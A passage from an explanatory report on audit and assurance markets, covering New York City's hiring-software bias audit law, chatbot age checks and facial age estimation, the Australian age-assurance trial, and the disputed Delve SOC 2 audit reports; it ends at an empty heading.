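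Auditors also told Wright and colleagues in these interviews that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it. Those clients broke the law if they kept using the software. Auditors gain from stricter enforcement, so they have some reason to describe the market as worse than it is. But their accounts are consistent with the high ratios in the published audits, and outsiders had almost no other way to learn about the unpublished ones.

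### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits the city requires and so has a financial interest in stronger enforcement.

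The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the state auditors called 311, the city's hotline, and tried to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of these test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had chosen the companies from the Cornell researchers' and the ACLU's lists of employers with published audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

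The gap between one and 17 resembles the gap that the second measurements revealed in Gujarat, but the state auditors reviewed documents and did not retest the software. Their findings therefore concern whether employers followed the audit rules, and nobody has confirmed the 17 as violations.

Part of the explanation is a lack of expertise. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) describes an "education-first approach" to employers. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation was available to give technical help, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, by the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), notes that the department did not consistently use this help to decide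 whether the law covered a tool.

The department told the Comptroller that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had done little to look for them. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office and watch for overdue audits. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

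Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* said Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. That could help Local Law 144, although the department also has pricing and subscriptions to deal with. The law's core duties had not changed by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt described the same annual audit, published summary and notice.

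### Employer discretion or weak enforcement

Employers' discretion over whether the law covers them explains the missing audits better than it explains the poor ones. An employer can keep its software running, tell recruiters to give the score no more weight than an interview, and conclude that it needs no audit. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool. Audits may also be missing because few employers use software that meets the law's definition. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report says more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. But some of that software may never score anyone, so the difference doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

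The 32 companies had all published audits, so discretion can't explain their problems. Weak enforcement is the better explanation, because the department had the reports and missed most of what the state auditors found.

Relying on complaints also makes the scope problem worse, because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know that software scored the application and so has no reason to complain. Repairing the hotline would help people who already suspect a violation, but the employers that hide their software most completely would still face the fewest complaints.

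The department might overcome this by questioning employers on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office says the law does allow proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask employers which tools they use and watch recruiters use them. It would still have to establish how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, and there may be no record of that. A law covering any software that scores applicants would be easier to enforce. The definition is probably a more basic cause of the missing audits than weak enforcement, because even a determined regulator would struggle to disprove an employer's claim to be exempt.

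### What the law created

Defenders of the law can point to an audit industry and methods that barely existed before it. The department's slides for a *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) show that it briefed auditors that year, and Gerchick and colleagues later counted 11 auditors in the published reports. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts practices from financial auditing to the law's requirements. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) discuss the law's limitations and describe software that their company, Eticas, built to automate the audits.

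The published reports are useful even when they are poor. Researchers could find the random scores and missing data because employers had to post their results, whereas the public in Gujarat could not see any of the pollution audits that CAG examined. Gerchick and colleagues turned the New York reports into an open dataset, which lawmakers elsewhere can use to write better rules.

The law left many of the methods to the people selling the audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules don't settle how an auditor should get access to a system, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The department said it set no requirements for test data so that best practices could develop. That was reasonable in a new field, but it also let auditors test software on invented applicants and publish the results as a bias audit.

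Illinois and Connecticut have since chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees about the AI. Connecticut drew on New York City's law for rules that take effect in October 2027, but it requires notices instead of bias audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that a Connecticut court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. Employers there therefore have a reason to pay for such tests, but they don't have to publish the results.

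## Chatbot safety tools and age checks for young users

New York City's market in bias audits developed after the city passed a law, but chatbot companies began restricting what children could do with their chatbots before any American state had a chatbot law with specific protections for minors. Their record is therefore a better test of the claim that private tools protect people sooner than law does. Most of the companies' measures are safety tools, so someone still has to test whether they work.

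### Lawsuits, company tools and California's law

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots, including imitations of video-game heroes and celebrities. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death. The same day, the company introduced changes to block sexual dialogue between its chatbots and minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More lawsuits followed against Character.AI and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports seven lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025 over psychological harm.

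California responded with SB 243, a law on "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires every operator to publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York already had a law on companion chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's as the first with protections tailored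 to minors.

The table lists the companies' measures alongside the lawsuits and legislation. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, provides the dates for SB 243, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) gives the hearing date of a bill to strengthen it. The dates for Character.AI's ban come from Fortune (2025) and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The dates for OpenAI's main tools come from the company's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

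| Date | What companies did | What courts and lawmakers saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual dialogue with minors | Setzer's family sues Character.AI |
| January 30, 2025 | | Senator Padilla introduces SB 243 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces a plan to predict users' ages | The legislature passes SB 243 |
| October 13, 2025 | | The governor signs SB 243 |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, with a two-hour daily limit until it starts | |
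| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI's ban takes effect | |
| January 1, 2026 | | SB 243 takes effect |
| January 13, 2026 | | A Senate committee hears SB 300, the bill to strengthen SB 243 |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction, in addition to its existing parental controls | |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | |
| July 1, 2027 | | Operators' annual reports to the state begin |

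Character.AI's ban took effect 37 days before SB 243. It also went further, because SB 243 lets minors keep using companion chatbots and doesn't require age checks. But the ban came 13 months after the Setzer lawsuit, and the company announced it 16 days after the governor signed the bill. Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the ban followed growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits.

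Character.AI's first restrictions came three months before Padilla introduced the bill, but there is little sign that they came before the threat of legal action. Such changes take more than a day to build, so the company had probably been preparing them before the family sued, although it may have expected the suit. The family sued under existing law, and a company that fears a wrongful-death verdict is under legal pressure even if no statute mentions chatbots.

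Supporters of private tools can fairly reply that companies move quickly once they decide to act. Character.AI's ban took effect 27 days after the company announced it, while SB 243 took effect 11 months after it was introduced. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to check ages. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* points out that the company had said it would give adults some previously restricted content, and that it first had to know which users were adults.

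SB 243 gives operators little reason to check users' ages. Its special duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks may have fewer duties. Both companies adopted age checks anyway, which suggests that lawsuits, publicity and OpenAI's plans for adult content mattered more than the statute's wording.

### What the tools do and who has tested them

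Before the ban, Character.AI asked users for a date of birth but did not verify it, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website. The company's new system combines its own age checks with those of outside suppliers. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that the announcement raised questions about how the company would verify ages.

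OpenAI's software first estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 without checking a face or a document. It uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use. If the software isn't confident, the account gets the safer teen version. An adult mistaken for a teenager can regain full access by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-verification company. According to an OpenAI help page, predictions can change, so an adult's account may move to the teen version after months on the ordinary one.

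The teen version reduces exposure to graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and content promoting unhealthy dieting. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also instructed the model in this version not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These protections apply by default, but parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, change some settings and be notified in certain high-risk situations. The defaults may well reach far more teenagers than the controls do, but OpenAI did not say in either announcement how many families had linked accounts.

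There is little independent evidence on how well any of this works. OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models handle difficult conversations with teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and similar subjects. These are useful, but the company is checking its own products. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, examined AI companions independently and, according to Hwb, concluded that they pose unacceptable risks and that nobody under 18 should use them. That finding supports keeping children off such services, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's newer protections reduce harm. To find out, someone outside the company would have to test the adult and teen versions with the same conversations, compare the answers, and check how many real teenagers ended up in the teen version.

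California's annual reports will only partly fill the gap. Operators must count how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. A rising count could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. The law doesn't require an outside auditor to check the figures.

UK law requires some online services to protect children, and the regulator, Ofcom, has begun to study the age checks in use. It found that pornography, social media and dating services adopted checks rapidly in the first six months of the new duties. Ofcom described these findings as early and did not reach a final conclusion about whether the checks were effective.

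### How software estimates age from a face

Accuracy is easier to test for age checks that use a photograph. A developer trains the software on photographs of people of known age. When a new person takes a selfie, the software estimates their age from the pixel values. It doesn't have to identify the person, and the operator can delete the photograph afterwards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has continuously tested software that estimates age from photographs since 2023. Any developer can submit an algorithm free of charge. NIST runs each one on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Developers never see the photographs, so they cannot tune their software to the test (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*). NIST publishes the results under each developer's name.

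Unlike the plants under Gujarat's old system, the vendors don't pay their tester, NIST, which can measure errors against an agreed answer, the person's birth date. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) included results for 33 algorithms by August 2025 and is updated as new results arrive.

The software has improved, but it remains imprecise. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in the first round of the new tests. NIST also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. Their estimates of his age changed by an average of about one to three years from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. In a short video of another man, estimates changed when he talked, smiled, frowned or took off his glasses.

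### Why the pass mark is higher than the legal age

With errors of this size, a service that admitted everyone estimated to be 18 or older would let in many 17-year-olds. Operators can add a buffer by setting the pass mark higher, much as a shop may ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. People whose estimates fall below the mark have to prove their age another way. A larger buffer keeps out more minors, but it also means more adults have to take this extra step.

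NIST tested an algorithm from Yoti, a British age-check company, on photographs from immigration offices. The table applies the error rates from that test to a hypothetical 1,000 minors and 10,000 adults trying to use a service for over-18s.

| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors wrongly admitted, out of 1,000 | Adults sent for another check, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 48 | 530 |
| 25 | 16 | 920 |
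| 28 | 4 | 1,520 |
| 31 | 1 | 2,160 |

Raising the mark from 22 to 25 keeps out 32 more minors and delays 390 more adults, or about 12 adults for each minor. Going from 25 to 28 delays 50 adults for each additional minor kept out, and going from 28 to 31 delays more than 200. These ratios depend on how many minors try to get in. NIST's margins of error are also wide. At a mark of 25, for example, the check could plausibly admit anywhere from 8 to 24 minors.

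The adults in this calculation are spread evenly between 18 and 71, and most look well over 25. But with the mark at 25, the same algorithm would send about nine in ten 18-year-olds and three in four 20-year-olds for another check. A chatbot with many users in their late teens and twenties would therefore inconvenience a larger share of its adult users than the table suggests. An adult who has no identity document, or doesn't want to hand one over, may stay locked out.

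The oldest minors are the most likely to pass an age check. With the age threshold set at 25, Yoti's algorithm passed 1 percent of 14-year-olds and almost 7 percent of 17-year-olds. Among 17-year-olds born in East Asia, it passed about 12 percent of girls but only 2 percent of boys. NIST found that most algorithms had higher error rates for girls and women, although the pattern varied.

The choice of supplier matters even more. With the mark still at 25, the best algorithms admitted about 3 in 1,000 minors and the worst admitted 293. A parent who hears that a service "uses age estimation" can't tell which algorithm it bought. The ranking also changes as developers submit new versions. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog's algorithm had the lowest error rate in NIST's May 2026 update, wrongly passing 1.7 percent of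 minors at a mark of 25. That figure may cover a different mix of ages from the 3 in 1,000, so it doesn't show that the technology got worse.

### From a laboratory result to a working age check

NIST tests prototypes, which may differ from the products that companies sell. It doesn't certify them or set a minimum accuracy. Most of its photographs were taken in offices with standard lighting. Many algorithms were less accurate on the poorer webcam pictures taken at borders, which may be more like a teenager's selfie. The tests also leave out disguises and other deliberate attempts to fool the camera. Operators need separate defences against these, and those defences also need testing.

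OpenAI's arrangement shows why the accuracy of the selfie check may matter less than it seems. The camera only comes into play after the behavioural software has flagged an account and its owner has appealed. The share of teenagers who end up in the adult version is roughly

m + (1 − m) × a × f

where m is the share that the behavioural software misses, a is the share of flagged teenagers who try the selfie check, and f is the share of those whom it wrongly passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses 10 percent, half of the others appeal, and the selfie check wrongly passes 2 percent of those. Then 10.9 percent of teenagers get the adult version. A perfect selfie check would reduce that only to 10 percent.

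The most important number is therefore m, and OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced age prediction. NIST's programme can't supply m because it covers only faces. An outside tester could estimate it if OpenAI let the tester compare predictions with the known ages of a sample of consenting users. NIST's August 2025 results also didn't list Persona as a developer, although Persona might use an algorithm that another company submitted.

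### The certifier that ran Australia's trial

Australia's government planned to restrict social media accounts to people aged 16 or over and wanted to know whether age checks could work. It commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British company that tests and certifies age-check products, to run a trial. ACCS assessed 48 vendors and more than 60 technologies through laboratory tests, interviews, trials in schools and mystery shopping, according to the trial's website. Its main report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), concluded that age checks can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively".

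ACCS also had a large part in writing the rules for its industry. Its chief executive, Tony Allen, directed the trial. His biography on the trial's website, Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Tony Allen*, lists him as technical editor of ISO/IEC 27566, the international series of standards on age checks, and chair of the British committee on the subject.

Vendors in the trial had to describe their products in statements based on the draft standard, and Allen briefed them on how to do so, Biometric Update reported. ACCS then used the statements to design the tests. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, the volume on age estimation, found that vendors were "demonstrating readiness for certification" and meeting the expectations of the final draft.

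ISO and the IEC published the first part of the standard in December 2025. Allen's company, ACCS, would now offer certification against it, according to Biometric Update's *First international standard on age assurance sees publication*. ACCS also runs the certification programme for a more detailed age-check standard from IEEE, an engineering association, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS partners with IEEE on certification program for 2089.1 age assurance standard*.

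ACCS therefore stood to gain if Australia decided that age checks worked, and if vendors became familiar with a standard it would later certify against. The Australian Department of Infrastructure calls ACCS "an independent provider", and it was independent in the sense that it didn't make the products and the government paid for the trial, so no vendor could withhold the fee over a bad result. But the vendors were existing or potential customers for its certificates, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

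Allen did not control the standard alone. BSI, the British standards body, says that regulators, industry, civil society and assurance firms contributed to it. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, also contributed (*New ISO/IEC standard provides framework for privacy-preserving age assurance*). The UK government supported the original proposal, according to *ISO/IEC 27566-1* by the Age Verification Providers Association, the vendors' trade body. But the industry had other ways to influence the work. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that the draft had advanced after participants reached a consensus at an age-check industry summit, part of an event series that Allen created.

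Some of the industry's influence has helped outsiders, including critics and rival certifiers, who can now read this standard's requirements for free. ISO normally charges for its standards, but the European Commission, a United Nations telecommunications agency and the vendors' trade body persuaded it to waive the fee, Biometric Update reported.

### Safeguards and objections

The organisers of the Age Assurance Technology Trial anticipated complaints about conflicts of interest and disclosed in a public register that ACCS sells testing and certification to age-check companies. They said the trial was open to vendors that were not ACCS clients and pointed readers to a list of those that were. They also disclosed that Iain Corby, who led the trial's work with outside groups, was executive director of the vendors' trade body. They kept him out of all testing.

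According to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *An impartial approach*, an ethics committee oversaw the trial, and ACCS was accredited under an international standard that requires certifiers to protect their impartiality. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, reviewed the trial from outside.

These were serious precautions, and the register disclosed more than many commercial auditors do about their clients. But Allen's entry lists only his company's certification business and omits his work on the standard that shaped the tests, although his biography on the same website describes that work. Excluding Corby from testing dealt with his conflict directly, whereas Allen continued to direct the project and the organisers handled his conflict mainly through disclosure and outside review.

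Vendors also saw provisional results and had about a month to correct errors. This is a normal courtesy, since a tester can misconfigure a product, but it also lets vendors dispute unwelcome findings, which the public has no equivalent chance to do. Publishing the provisional results beside the final ones would show whether the corrections mostly favoured the vendors.

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, sat on the trial's advisory board and became its best-known critic. He left the board in August 2025 and later attacked the trial's methods and accused the government of chasing sound bites, according to Biometric Update. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, said the findings "accidentally prove" that the social media ban was unworkable. In reply to Pane, Allen told Biometric Update that the full report addressed all the group's points in considerable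 detail. Biometric Update is an industry trade publication and accused Pane of hyperbole in its headline, so it is not a neutral source.

Part of this dispute is about how to read the conclusion. The main report said that ACCS had validated vendors' claims against the project's criteria. If a product's claims are modest, they can be validated even though it lets many children through. "Can be done" also describes what good products achieve, while parents and regulators need to know how well the product on a particular service works. The two can differ widely, as NIST's results show, with a hundredfold range between the best and worst algorithms.

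None of this proves that ACCS's interests distorted the results. Governments could learn more by having NIST or a similar public laboratory test a sample of the trial's products, to see whether any that passed in Australia did much worse in the new tests.

The conflict of interest may matter more in the unfinished parts of ISO/IEC 27566. The published part sets a framework and lists the characteristics of a good age check, such as performance, privacy and security. Later parts will cover the methods and how to measure their performance. Their drafters will have to decide which photographs, ages and pass marks to use in tests, and NIST's results show that each of these choices can change how accurate a product appears.

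## Delve and the market for security audit reports

Security audits of software companies are harder to scrutinise than Australia's age-check trial, whose reports were public. A company normally shows its audit report only to its customers, in confidence. In December 2025, a leak let outsiders compare several hundred such reports prepared through Delve, an American start-up. In March 2026, an anonymous group of Delve customers alleged that much of the auditing behind the reports never happened. Delve denies this, and the allegations remain unproven.

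### What a SOC 2 report contains

The reports follow SOC 2, the attestation that US business buyers commonly demand from software suppliers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (AICPA, 2020). The criteria cover whether a system keeps intruders out, runs when promised and processes data correctly, and whether the supplier protects confidential and personal information.

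A supplier can order an examination against any combination of the five categories, so two companies can both hold a SOC 2 report after very different examinations. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, made this point in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy. She objects to the phrase "SOC certification" because the report contains the signed opinion of a certified public accountant (CPA). State law allows only a licensed CPA to give that opinion, and the report is meant to be as reliable as an audit of financial statements.

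For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the supplier had suitably designed controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often three months. A screenshot of an encrypted laptop may be enough for Type I, but Type II requires evidence that the laptop stayed encrypted. IANS faculty member Jeff Brown stresses in the security research firm's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that even a Type II report was never a guarantee of security.

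The supplier describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant must design the tests, carry them out and write up the results. AICPA standards require the accountant to be independent of the supplier, so the accountant cannot take on management's responsibilities or act as the supplier's advocate.

Dozens of vendors now sell software for this process. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the tools can connect to a supplier's systems and collect evidence in one place, so the supplier doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. Most of the new vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the opinion, so some refer their customers to a network of firms that can. An accountant may then get hundreds of clients from one vendor. This raises the future fees at stake in the incentive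 formula from Gujarat, because an accountant who annoys the vendor could lose all those clients at once.

### The leak and the text analysis

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar met as first-year students at MIT, founded Delve in 2023 and later dropped out. The company went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in 2025. It promised that AI would get customers through SOC 2 and similar checks in days instead of months. It says it has more than 1,700 customers.

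In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed several hundred of Delve's customers. The email said that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public, and claimed that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports", and assured them that their reports were valid. Delve closed access, but copies of the files were already circulating. An employee of one customer then worked with people at other customers to examine the files. They published their findings in *Delve*, on the newsletter site Substack, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

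The group had 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A search for repeated passages found one sentence about scanning devices in 493 of the reports, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake in 492. The reports probably represent fewer than 494 customers, because the spreadsheet also contained repeat drafts and test entries.

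The results in the 259 Type II reports look copied. Every report states that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because there had been none, that no customer had left, and that no key staff had changed roles significantly. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million.

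Some drafts contained test results and an auditor's opinion before the customer had filled in the description of its system. In one test entry, somebody had typed "g" as the company's name, and the software still produced an "Independent Service Auditor's Report". Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

### Delve's denial and what the files can settle

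In Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company rejected each of the main allegations.

| What DeepDelver found | What DeepDelver alleges | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts already contain test results and an opinion | Delve writes the conclusions and auditors sign them without a real review | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Nearly all the reports share the same text | Delve does not tailor its work to each customer | Customers adopt standard controls, and auditors supply the templates, so the wording overlaps |
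| Delve's forms come with ready-written board minutes | Delve supplies invented evidence | The templates are starting points that customers must review and edit |
| Hundreds of reports carry the name of one audit firm, Accorp | Delve relies on firms that approve whatever it sends them | Customers can use their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network of accredited firms |

Delve itself says the drafts came before the auditors' tests, so the test results in the leaked drafts were at best placeholders. The dispute is about what the auditors did next. DeepDelver compared one customer's draft with its final report and found that the only change was a digital signature, and says the same is true of the other reports. This fits the allegation of rubber-stamping, but an auditor who tested everything and found no problems might also have left the draft unchanged. The auditors' working papers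 could show which happened, but the leak didn't include them.

Standard controls can explain why descriptions look alike, and DeepDelver had no large set of reports from other vendors for comparison. But standard controls don't explain identical results. The software start-up Lovable used Delve with a different audit firm, and according to DeepDelver, Lovable's report had tests and conclusions specific to the company. An auditor working with Delve could evidently write its own conclusions. Delve's later defence that overlap is normal is also hard to reconcile with an earlier Delve article, quoted by DeepDelver, which claimed that "no two audit reports are the same".

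The allegation of invented evidence depends more on the anonymous author's word. The author says their company adopted Delve's minutes for a board meeting that never took place, and that Delve marked security checks as passed for employees who had not done them. Delve's answer about templates addresses the minutes, because a company that had held a meeting could have edited the text, but it doesn't address the employee checks. The author also admits that the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a buyer false answers based on them. As an insider, the author knows how the process worked but also has a reason to blame Delve.

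DeepDelver says more than 99 percent of Delve's customers over six months went through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. The spreadsheet can't confirm that figure because it was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits" and would be full of Accorp's work however many other firms Delve used. DeepDelver also alleges that both firms operate from India behind American mailing addresses. If true, this would contradict Delve's sales pitch about auditors based in the United States, but an auditor's location doesn't show whether it did the work. The files also don't show what anyone at Delve or the audit firms believed about the reports.

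Delve's founders responded again in a video on April 3. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, they denied that the source was a whistleblower, blamed a malicious cyberattack and described the reports as a "coordinated smear campaign". Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. The source's motives matter more for the claims that rest on personal experience than for the text of the drafts, which Kaushik had acknowledged in December and which anyone with the files can search. Delve also offered its active customers free re-audits and said it was rebuilding its network of auditors.

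### Investors, courts and the AICPA inquiry

Y Combinator removed Delve from its company directory, and Kocalar wrote that the two had "parted ways". Insight Partners, which led Delve's 2025 funding round, also distanced itself, according to *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. A newsletter from the business magazine Inc. reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rival platforms. Investors and customers may leave a company to protect their own reputations, so these departures don't establish that the allegations are true. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a weaker source than the others, mentions a class action.

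The AICPA has confirmed it is looking into anonymous allegations about "a compliance vendor", without naming the company. It says it will act against members who broke professional standards, had no licence or did not take part in peer review, the profession's system for checking accounting firms' work. The AICPA can investigate only its own members and those of some state accounting societies (AICPA, 2023). Delve says it is a software platform, not an audit firm, so it probably falls outside that authority. The AICPA can also refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

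### Why nobody objected earlier

Many buyers only wanted to know that a report existed. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes purchasing departments that demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on. The accounting commentator Oliver calls it a "checkbox exercise" in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. DeepDelver says quite a few large customers never looked at the company's report.

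A careful reader of a single report could have found problems without the leak. According to DeepDelver, the Type II reports signed by Accorp claimed to cover all five categories of criteria but included tests only for security. One control required the company to carry cyber insurance, and its listed result was that nobody could test it because no cyber incident had occurred.

Some buyers did ask the author's company for its latest risk assessment and the report of its penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. The company couldn't produce a genuine version of either and lost several deals. But a suspicious buyer can choose another supplier and has little reason to warn anyone else. The strongest evidence of copying appears only when someone compares reports from different companies. Because the reports were confidential, they were harder to compare than New York City's published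 bias audits.

Sellers competed on speed and price. DeepDelver says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then $13,000, and insisted several times that it would lose money by going lower. When the buyer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had cost nothing, $6,000 would have paid for the testing at $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the penetration test never took place and that Delve accepted an automated scan instead.

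The group later approached Gradient directly. After some haggling, a director offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. DeepDelver has kept those messages private, so readers can't check them. A low fee limits the hours of work it can pay for, as it did in Gujarat, but it doesn't prove that an auditor skipped the work.

Delve's customers also saved time. The author estimates that Delve's process took about four hours plus two for each employee, or 44 hours for a company of 20 people. Doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. A start-up trying to close a sale had a strong reason to accept the faster process, especially when well-known companies appeared to be using it.

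### The AICPA's warnings and reforms

Specialists had noticed the problem before DeepDelver published anything, and two discussed it without naming Delve. In February 2026, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, warned in the Journal of Accountancy that "fast and easy" examinations might sacrifice quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, a director at the certification firm Schellman, said of some cheap providers that any five of their reports were identical except for the client's logo.

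Linton and O'Brien both work for firms that lose business to cheaper providers, so they have a commercial reason to criticise those providers. The AICPA has a similar conflict because it publishes the criteria, represents the accountants who sell the examinations and oversees the reviews of their work. Software vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, which benefits a small company if the accountant still does the tests.

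AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), published in April, gives guidance to accountants who do business with these vendors. A companion article, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, explains which arrangements can threaten an accountant's independence. The accountant may depend on one vendor for referrals or accept the vendor's deadlines, or the vendor may sell the examination as part of a package and set the accountant's fee. An accountant who can't remove a significant threat should decline the work. The article also warns that promises such as a "100% pass rate" may break the rules on advertising, even when the vendor makes them. DeepDelver says Delve told customers that none of them had ever failed an audit.

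This guidance applies existing rules, and accountants still have to judge their own independence. The changes to peer review could have more effect. In a peer review, an independent evaluator examines a firm's accounting and auditing practice under a programme that the AICPA oversees. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that a May 2026 alert told reviewers that inspecting one SOC 2 examination is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, the reviewer may compare several examinations, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer may conclude that the firm broke professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay for outside reviews. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early and help them choose which examinations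 to inspect.

Comparing five reports would probably have exposed the copying in the leaked drafts, if the final versions were the same. But a firm could avoid detection by varying its wording, which a language model can do easily. The peer reviewer also studies the accountant's reports and files without going back to the client to test its laptops, unlike Gujarat's engineers, who went back to measure the chimneys. Peer review misses firms that never enrol, and Pawlicki says unlicensed people who sign these opinions as CPAs are breaking state law. The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality, but buyers who don't read the reports may not check what the badge is based on.

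In *Boardroom*, a column in the internal auditors' professional magazine, Kelly (2026) urged company directors to question the reliability of "SOC audit mills".

### Security controls and AI behaviour

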